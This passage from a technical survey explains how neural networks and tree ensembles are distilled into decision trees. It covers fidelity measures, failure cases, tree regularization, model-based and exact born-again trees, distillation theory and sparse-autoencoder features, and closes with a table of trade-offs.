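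VIPER's tree is small partly because it gives little weight to states where the choice of action hardly matters, so it may poorly explain what the network does in those states. Li and colleagues compared two Pong trees that had the same maximum size, 80, and earned about the same reward. One came from VIPER and the other from their own method, which learns only from states the network visits and weighs each action by its effect on future reward. The distance between the states the tree reached and those the network reached was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for their method. A third tree, from a version of VIPER that never learned from the tree's own games, was about equally faithful by their account but scored −7.6 instead of 21.

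### Failures that an average does not show

A policy's mistakes affect which inputs it sees next. A tree that steers slightly wrong may reach a part of the road that the network never visits, and nothing in its training data covers what to do there. Li and colleagues cite a bound on the damage:

J(tree) ≤ J(network) + T²ε,

where J is the total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and ε is the tree's rate of disagreement on states the network visits. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and the tree disagrees on 0.1% of them. That is only 0.2 disagreements per episode on average, but the bound allows an extra cost of 40. Most trees will do better than this worst case, but 99.9% fidelity on the network's own states does not rule it out.

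The car-racing trees have a related weakness. Dahlin and colleagues recorded 4,068 video frames from 12 laps on three tracks and held out a random tenth of them to measure fidelity. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so most test frames probably had a close match in the training data. The trees drove complete laps, which is stronger evidence, but only on the tracks they were trained on. The agreement of over 99% is therefore weak evidence of fidelity on a new track.

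A tree that plays perfectly in tests can still fail in rare cases. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree with 31 nodes on a simplified Pong in which the paddle only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in simulation. They then used a solver to check every permitted starting position and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although it may have had other failures that nobody found.

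The researchers repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. A tree of this size can therefore be useful even when it copies the network imperfectly, but the proof does not apply to the network itself.

A simplified copy of a network can also perform worse or better than the original when the inputs change. The bracket-matching models described earlier did worse on new patterns after Friedman and colleagues cut down their internal vectors. But when the researchers made a model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified copy did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so someone who studied that copy would have overestimated the model.

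Similar gaps also appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplified copies of them were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps tended to be larger when the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller when several nearby clues helped with the prediction.

Simplifying a network may also remove hard features while preserving easy ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned to report an easy feature and a hard one. The researchers simplified it by keeping only the directions in which its internal activity varied most. With two directions, the simplified version still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they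 kept at least four.

None of these copies was a tree, but a small greedy tree is likely to have the same bias because its first tests are the ones that remove the most error.

### Exact trees for small controllers

An exact tree avoids all of these failures because it makes the same choice as the network on every input. Chang and colleagues build one by branching on whether each unit is on, as in the conversion described earlier, and then on which action gets the highest score. Like Montens, they leave out branches that no input can reach.

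For a network with n inputs, hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … units and k possible actions, the number of leaves is at most

2ᵏ⁻¹ · Π_i [ C(N_i, 0) + C(N_i, 1) + … + C(N_i, n) ].

One of the study's mountain car networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three actions. The formula gives about 1.1 million leaves for this network, whereas its 64 hidden units have 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) on/off patterns. The real tree was probably far smaller, because every conversion in the study took less than a minute. But these controllers had only two or four inputs, and the leaf count from the formula grows quickly with the number of inputs.

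Exact trees can be larger than necessary. In the paper's worked example, the tree for a network with one hidden unit first tests whether x₁ > 0 and then whether x₁ > 0.001. Only the second test affects the action, so the tree has three leaves when two would be enough.

Chang and colleagues wanted trees that a solver could check rather than ones a person could read. Checking a controller through its tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network itself for the mountain car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. But checking many steps at once was still slow. For a mountain car network with one hidden unit, it took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps with the network and beyond 64 steps with the tree.

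### Whether a new sample changes the tree

Zhou and colleagues evaluated their method for stabilising trees, described earlier, on a random forest trained on artificial data with five features. They distilled the forest into a tree 100 times at each of three limits on the number of queries per test. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million. Average fidelity was about 95% at all three limits, so the extra queries made the trees more stable but hardly more faithful. This was an easy case, because they had designed the data to be almost tree-shaped.

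In one real example, a forest diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey. The distilled tree uses at most five questions per patient and matches the forest's diagnosis about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 queries per test, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. The original data came from only 836 patients.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, address instability that grows with depth. A small change in the first test changes which inputs reach the next one, and the differences build up from level to level. At each node, their method therefore chooses a test many times, with fresh queries each time, and keeps the most common result. They found that 100 repetitions worked well. In a simulation with nine tests, eight used the same feature every time and the ninth did so 97% of the time.

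They also prove that each test in the tree converges to the best one as the number of queries grows, provided that a single best test exists and the queries are spread uniformly over the input space. They estimate that uniform queries work only with fewer than about 20 numerical features, which excludes images.

A stable tree describes only one model, and another model of the same data can give a different tree. Lu and Lee distilled a random forest and an SVM, which both predicted Boston house prices fairly well, into trees. The forest's tree relied mostly on the neighbourhood's social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. The SVM's tree relied on social status, crime and the number of rooms. The tests at the top of the tree, the ones a person would read, accounted for 74.5% of the total error reduction in the forest's tree but only 26.3% in the SVM's.

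Zhou and colleagues did not test how much the tree would change if the forest were trained on different patients. To draw conclusions about depression rather than one forest, an auditor would need to retrain the forest as well as repeat the queries. The stability figures in both studies come from random forests, so a deep network might need far more queries before its tree stops changing.

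## Ways to get a smaller tree, and what each gives up

If no small tree copies a network closely, getting a smaller tree requires changing something else, such as the network, the leaves or the features the tree tests. Soft trees and local trees already involve trade-offs like this. A soft tree is shallow because every test uses every feature, and a local tree is small because it covers only altered copies of one input.

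### Train the network to resemble a tree

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to be easy to copy. But networks with different weights can be about equally accurate, and some of them may be more tree-like than others. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, look for these by training the network to minimise

prediction loss + λ · Ω(θ).

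θ is the set of all the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate Ω, the method fits a decision tree to the network's current predictions and finds the tree's average path length, which is the average number of tests an input passes through. In the two-word tree, the 80% of reviews without "bad" need one test and the other 20% need two, so the average is 1.2.

Gradient descent depends on how a small change in the weights would change the penalty, and fitting a tree doesn't provide that. A second, smaller network learns to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. It is trained on the weights the first network has had so far, plus some randomly chosen ones, each set paired with the path length of the tree it produces. This estimate can be differentiated, but its input is every weight in the first network, so the method would be hard to apply to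 a network with billions of weights. Wu and colleagues used it for networks with hundreds of units.

In an artificial task with 14 yes/no features, a weak penalty produced a tree with nine tests, while a strong penalty produced one with three, close to the rule that generated the data. The strong penalty also made the tree more stable, with seven of ten training runs producing the same one, whereas the trees varied widely with a weak penalty.

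The researchers then trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on hospital records and speech. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. A specialist in sepsis found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital looked stranger because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

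Some of these fidelity scores are less impressive than they look. One network predicted whether a patient would need a high dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Judging from the published tree, the network gave one of its two answers for at least 94% of the patient-hours used to fit the tree. A tree with no tests, which would always give that answer, would probably have matched the network about as well as the published tree, whose fidelity was 92.6%.

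Wu and colleagues report that their networks were more accurate than ordinary decision trees with similar path lengths. However, a network can only be more accurate than its own tree on inputs where the two disagree, so the tree cannot explain that advantage. Wu and colleagues accept this, and even consider perfect fidelity undesirable, because they want the network to do better on cases that a small tree handles badly. That suits someone who wants accurate predictions, but an auditor may care most about those cases.

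A tree with a short average path can also be hard to read, because it may still have hundreds of leaves for rare inputs. On the speech data, the penalty roughly doubled training time when the second network was retrained every epoch (one pass through the data), but added only about 4% when it was retrained every 25 epochs. The larger drawback is that the method produces a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

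### Give each region its own tree

A single tree for all patients may have to be either large or inaccurate. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions that an expert already recognises, such as patients in different hospital units, and fit a separate tree in each (*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*). A doctor then needs to read only the tree for the relevant region.

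The first version penalised the sum of the path lengths. This tended to reduce one region to a single answer while another stayed complicated, because that was an easy way to lower the total. The second version penalised only the region with the longest average path. Training took about nine times as long, probably because the longest average path kept switching between two regions. The final version penalises a few of the most complicated regions at once, which avoids both problems.

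They tested it on an artificial problem with five regions and only 250 noisy training points:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The penalty improved accuracy here partly because it stopped the network from fitting the noise. The problem also suited the method, since the true pattern changed from region to region.

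On six real datasets, the regional trees had an average fidelity of 89%, ranging from 88% to 91%. Even with several trees, about one prediction in nine went unexplained. Experts chose the regions for the two medical datasets, and a clustering program chose them for the other four. When a program chooses the regions, a reader may struggle to tell which tree applies, which makes the trees much less useful as explanations.

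### Put a formula in each leaf

An ordinary tree gives a single answer at each leaf, so it needs many leaves to follow a steady slope. A model-based tree has a small model in each leaf, usually a weighted sum of the features. The exact tree for the network that computed x² was model-based, with a straight line in each of its five leaves. A model-based surrogate only approximates the network, so one leaf can cover many of the network's linear regions if their formulas are similar.

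*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for building such trees. The simplest, SLIM, tries every possible split, fits a linear model on each side and keeps the split with the smallest squared error. The other three, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, first use a statistical test to choose a feature and then look for the best split point.

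One of their test functions was

y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃,

with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, plus a little noise. A linear model can represent everything except the last term, in which x₃ changes the effect of x₂. If a tree cuts the range of x₃ into k equal slices and fits a linear model in each, the share of the variation it leaves unexplained is 0.15/k². One slice therefore gives an R² of 0.85, two give 0.96 and sixteen give 0.999. This agrees closely with the experiment, where SLIM's trees averaged 0.965 with about two leaves and 0.9995 with about sixteen. By a rough calculation, an ordinary tree with sixteen leaves would reach only about 0.9.

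The best algorithm depends on the function. In another test, the relationship was exactly linear within each of four groups. When the surrogates imitated XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, SLIM and GUIDE found four leaves every time. MOB and CTree mostly split on the wrong feature and needed many more leaves. For the smooth function above, MOB and CTree were more stable. With one setting, SLIM's trees for XGBoost had between 8 and 17 leaves over 100 runs, while MOB's had between 11 and 15.

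The number of leaves understates how long a model-based tree takes to read, because each leaf contains a linear formula. With three features, a leaf has four numbers (three weights and an intercept), so sixteen leaves have 64. With 784 pixels, a single leaf would have 785. People in the apartment-price experiments struggled to predict a linear model's output from eight features even when they could see its formula, and a model-based tree may contain many such formulas.

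Herbinger and colleagues tested only simulated data with three or four features, and the models they explained were linear models, additive models and boosted trees. A deep network's response to a single feature may be curved, in which case the tree needs more splits, and so more leaves, to follow the curve. Herbinger and colleagues suggest fitting curves in the leaves instead, which keeps the tree smaller but makes each leaf more complicated.

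### Search for the smallest exact tree

The greedy methods described earlier can produce trees that are larger than necessary. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents a method that instead finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a random forest, or another set of trees that vote, on every possible input.

A single tree can reproduce a forest exactly because the forest uses a limited number of thresholds. If its trees compare age only with 30 and 50, for example, the forest gives the same answer for any two people between those ages unless they differ in some other feature. Together, the thresholds divide the input space into boxes called cells, and the forest gives one answer throughout each cell. An exact tree therefore needs no thresholds beyond those in the forest.

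The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers in larger ones. Let R be a block of neighbouring cells and D(R) the smallest depth of an exact tree for it. If every cell in R has the same class, D(R) is 0. Otherwise,

D(R) = min over splits of [ 1 + max( D(left part), D(right part) ) ].

Suppose a forest consists of three trees, each testing one of the yes/no features a, b and c, and the majority vote decides the result. The features divide the inputs into eight cells. If a is "yes", the result is "yes" when b or c is also "yes". If a is "no", both b and c must be "yes". Either case can take two more tests, so a single equivalent tree needs a depth of at least 3. A tree of that depth has six leaves, as many as the three small trees combined.

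The algorithm saves time by skipping splits that cannot help. If the left part needs at least as deep a tree as the right part, there is no need to try splits further right, because they only enlarge the left part. The problem is still NP-hard, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce 10¹⁰ cells and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ blocks.

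Vidal and colleagues applied the method to forests of ten trees, each of depth at most 3. They also tried a pruned version, which removes any split that has no training examples on one side.

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy, forest / pruned tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% / 94.6% |
| Re-arrest | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% / 66.0% |
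| Credit risk | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% / 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% / 75.0% |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0% / 79.0% |

The exact trees in the table have the smallest possible depth. Minimising the number of leaves instead cut the average from 567 to 227, but made the trees deeper. Even with the fewest possible leaves, a tree that exactly reproduces a small forest can be too large to read.

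Most of the tree's leaves cover combinations of feature values that never appeared in the training data, and some are impossible, such as a pregnant man. Pruning removes the branches that no training example reached, so the tree still gives the forest's answer for every training example. It is no longer guaranteed to do so for other inputs. The breast cancer tree and its forest differ in accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 0.7% of test cases.

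The pruned trees have 33 leaves on average, few enough for a person to read, and accuracy hardly changed. But pruning removes the part of the tree that shows what the forest predicts for unusual people.

A faster version of the algorithm guarantees an exact tree but not the smallest one. It took about 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds to minimize depth and 234 seconds to minimize the number of leaves. Its trees were about 20% larger. It handled a dataset with 50 features in under a minute.

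### Why this does not work for deep networks

The dynamic programme needs a finite set of cells, with the model's answer constant within each one. A deep network with numerical inputs usually has no such set of box-shaped cells, because its decision boundaries slope and curve. Even for the rule "positive if x₁ + x₂ > 0", a tree with single-feature tests would need infinitely many steps to match the sloping line. Oblique splits could follow the line exactly, but a network with many inputs can have far too many linear regions to search.

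Networks with yes/no inputs have a finite set of cells, and the method could work with only a few features. But 20 features give 3²⁰ blocks, or about 3.5 billion, and 100 give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Vidal and colleagues conclude that methods for networks remain mostly heuristic and that an exact copy is usually infeasible.

A more modest aim is to find the best tree of a fixed size. One way is to label a sample of inputs with the network's answers and use a solver to find the tree of that size that matches the most labels. Vidal and Ferry cite studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. A similar gain in fidelity would be useful, but no search can find a small faithful tree if none exists, as with the majority vote of 101 independent features.

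A decision diagram can avoid this problem because its branches can rejoin. For the vote of 101, it only has to tally the "yes" and "no" votes. Each side can have between 0 and 50 votes before the result is settled, so 51 × 51 = 2,601 tests are enough for an exact copy. Vidal and Ferry describe several solvers that train such diagrams. The drawback is that many sequences of votes can lead to the same ending, so a reader can no longer treat each ending as one simple rule. A single prediction can still take 101 tests.

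### Use the network's internal features to find a tree

Sometimes a small faithful tree exists but is hard to find. *Distillation theory* studies how much data and computing time it takes to turn one kind of model into another. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà proves that if a perfect copy is always possible, the number of sample inputs needed grows only in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the permitted rate of disagreement and δ is the permitted chance of failure. This number does not depend on how many candidate trees there are. The result does not cover computing time, however, and if no perfect copy exists, finding the best imperfect one can take far more data.

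Computing time is the harder problem for trees, and the network's internal activity can help. Suppose a network with d yes/no inputs computes exactly the same function as a tree with s nodes. Let φ(x) be the list of all its units' activations on input x. The theorem assumes that, for every partial path S starting at the root of the tree, there is a list of weights w_S such that

w_S · φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies every test on S, and 0 otherwise.

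Boix-Adserà calls this the linear representation property. In the two-word tree, one partial path is "contains 'bad' and 'not'", so some weighted sum of the network's activations must equal 1 for texts with both words and 0 for all others. The total size (norm) of the weights must also be at most τ.

The algorithm has two phases:

1. Start with single conditions, such as "contains 'bad'". For each one, fit a linear model, called a probe, that tries to predict from the activations whether the condition holds. Keep the conditions that the probes predict well, add one more condition to each, and repeat.
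2. Use dynamic programming to join the surviving paths into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

The first phase would be hopeless if too many combinations survived. The proof shows that, for combinations of k conditions, the number that small weights can represent is at most

2^(3k+4) · τ² · B²,

where B is the largest possible size of the activations. This limit doesn't grow directly with the number of input features, so the search can discard most combinations early.

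If all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm finds a tree of size s with an error of at most ε in polynomial time. Long paths matter little in this case because few inputs reach their ends. For other distributions, the time can also grow with 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. That is manageable for a balanced tree, but not for one with a few very long paths.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on deep networks trained to compute random trees with 100 yes/no features, using five trees of each depth from 2 to 5. In the table, k is the number of combinations the search kept in each round.

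| Depth | k | Fidelity for the five trees | Share of possible combinations probed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 200 | All 100% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 200 | All 100% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 94–100% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

There are roughly 2.5 billion combinations at depth 5, so even 0.02% of them meant about 540,000 probes. The result is still good evidence that these networks represented the partial paths in a usable form. But every network had learned a function that a small tree can compute. Boix-Adserà warns that networks also learn functions that no small tree computes, and suggests distilling those into other kinds of model. The method also gives up model-agnosticism, because it needs access to the network's internals.

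### Let the tree test concepts

The trees in Boix-Adserà's experiments still test the original inputs, and the internal features only guide the search. A tree can be much smaller if it tests better features. For the two-word model, the feature "contains both 'not' and 'bad'" reduces the tree to one test. This is an improvement because anyone can check that feature by reading the review.

Images need such features more than text does. Wu and colleagues considered trees of single-pixel tests unreadable, so for pictures of digits and clothes they used the average brightness of square patches. A reader can locate a patch, but its average brightness may not mean much. Wu and colleagues also describe neural-backed decision trees, an earlier method that replaces the last layer of a network with a tree. The tree's features then come from the earlier layers, which remain unexplained.

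Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find more readable features inside a network. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. An encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of features, h, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec.

The function σ is often ReLU. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

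The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most features off for any one input. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, but ideally each feature in h responds to only one.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature from a news classifier that responds to sports statistics. A decision tree could test whether that feature is active instead of testing for hundreds of numbers, team names and abbreviations. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges such features in a hierarchy, for example with company names under a more general feature. Unlike a decision tree, this hierarchy does not make predictions, but it could help a reader understand the features that a decision tree tests.

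It is not yet clear how small a faithful tree over these features would be. The layer-by-layer trees for digit networks are a reason for caution, because they shrank only as each test included more of the network's computation. In the extreme case, one feature could be the network's own answer, and a tree that tested only that feature would be perfectly faithful without explaining how the network reached its answer.

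So the features themselves become the hard part to understand, unless people can tell from the input alone when each one is active. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool helps by letting users type their own text and see whether it activates a feature. In a stricter test, people would predict the activation before seeing it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work that also recommends changing a feature and observing the effect, because the examples that activate it most strongly can suggest the wrong meaning.

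Even if every feature had a clear name, two problems would remain. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the network's activations perfectly, so its features may miss something the network uses. Paulo and Belrose (2026, cited in *ClasSAE*, 2026) report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two auditors who train their own autoencoders could therefore build trees for the same network from different features.

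| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree regularization | A short path for most predictions | The original network, and the cases where network and tree disagree |
| One tree per region | Small trees suited to familiar groups | A single overview, and in tests about 11% of predictions |
| Formulas in the leaves | High fidelity with fewer leaves, if the model is nearly linear in each region | Leaves that are quick to read |
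| Smallest exact tree for a forest | The same answer on every input | Often readability, and any use on most deep networks |
| Pruned exact tree for a forest | The forest's answers on all training data | Any guarantee for other inputs |
| Best tree of a fixed size | A readable size | Fidelity, if every faithful tree is larger |
| Decision diagram | Exact answers without duplicated branches | A separate rule for each ending |
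| Search guided by internal features | Tests on the original inputs | Model-agnosticism, and any use where no small tree exists |
| Tests on learned concepts | A small tree, if the concepts fit the task | An explanation of how the network computes the concepts |
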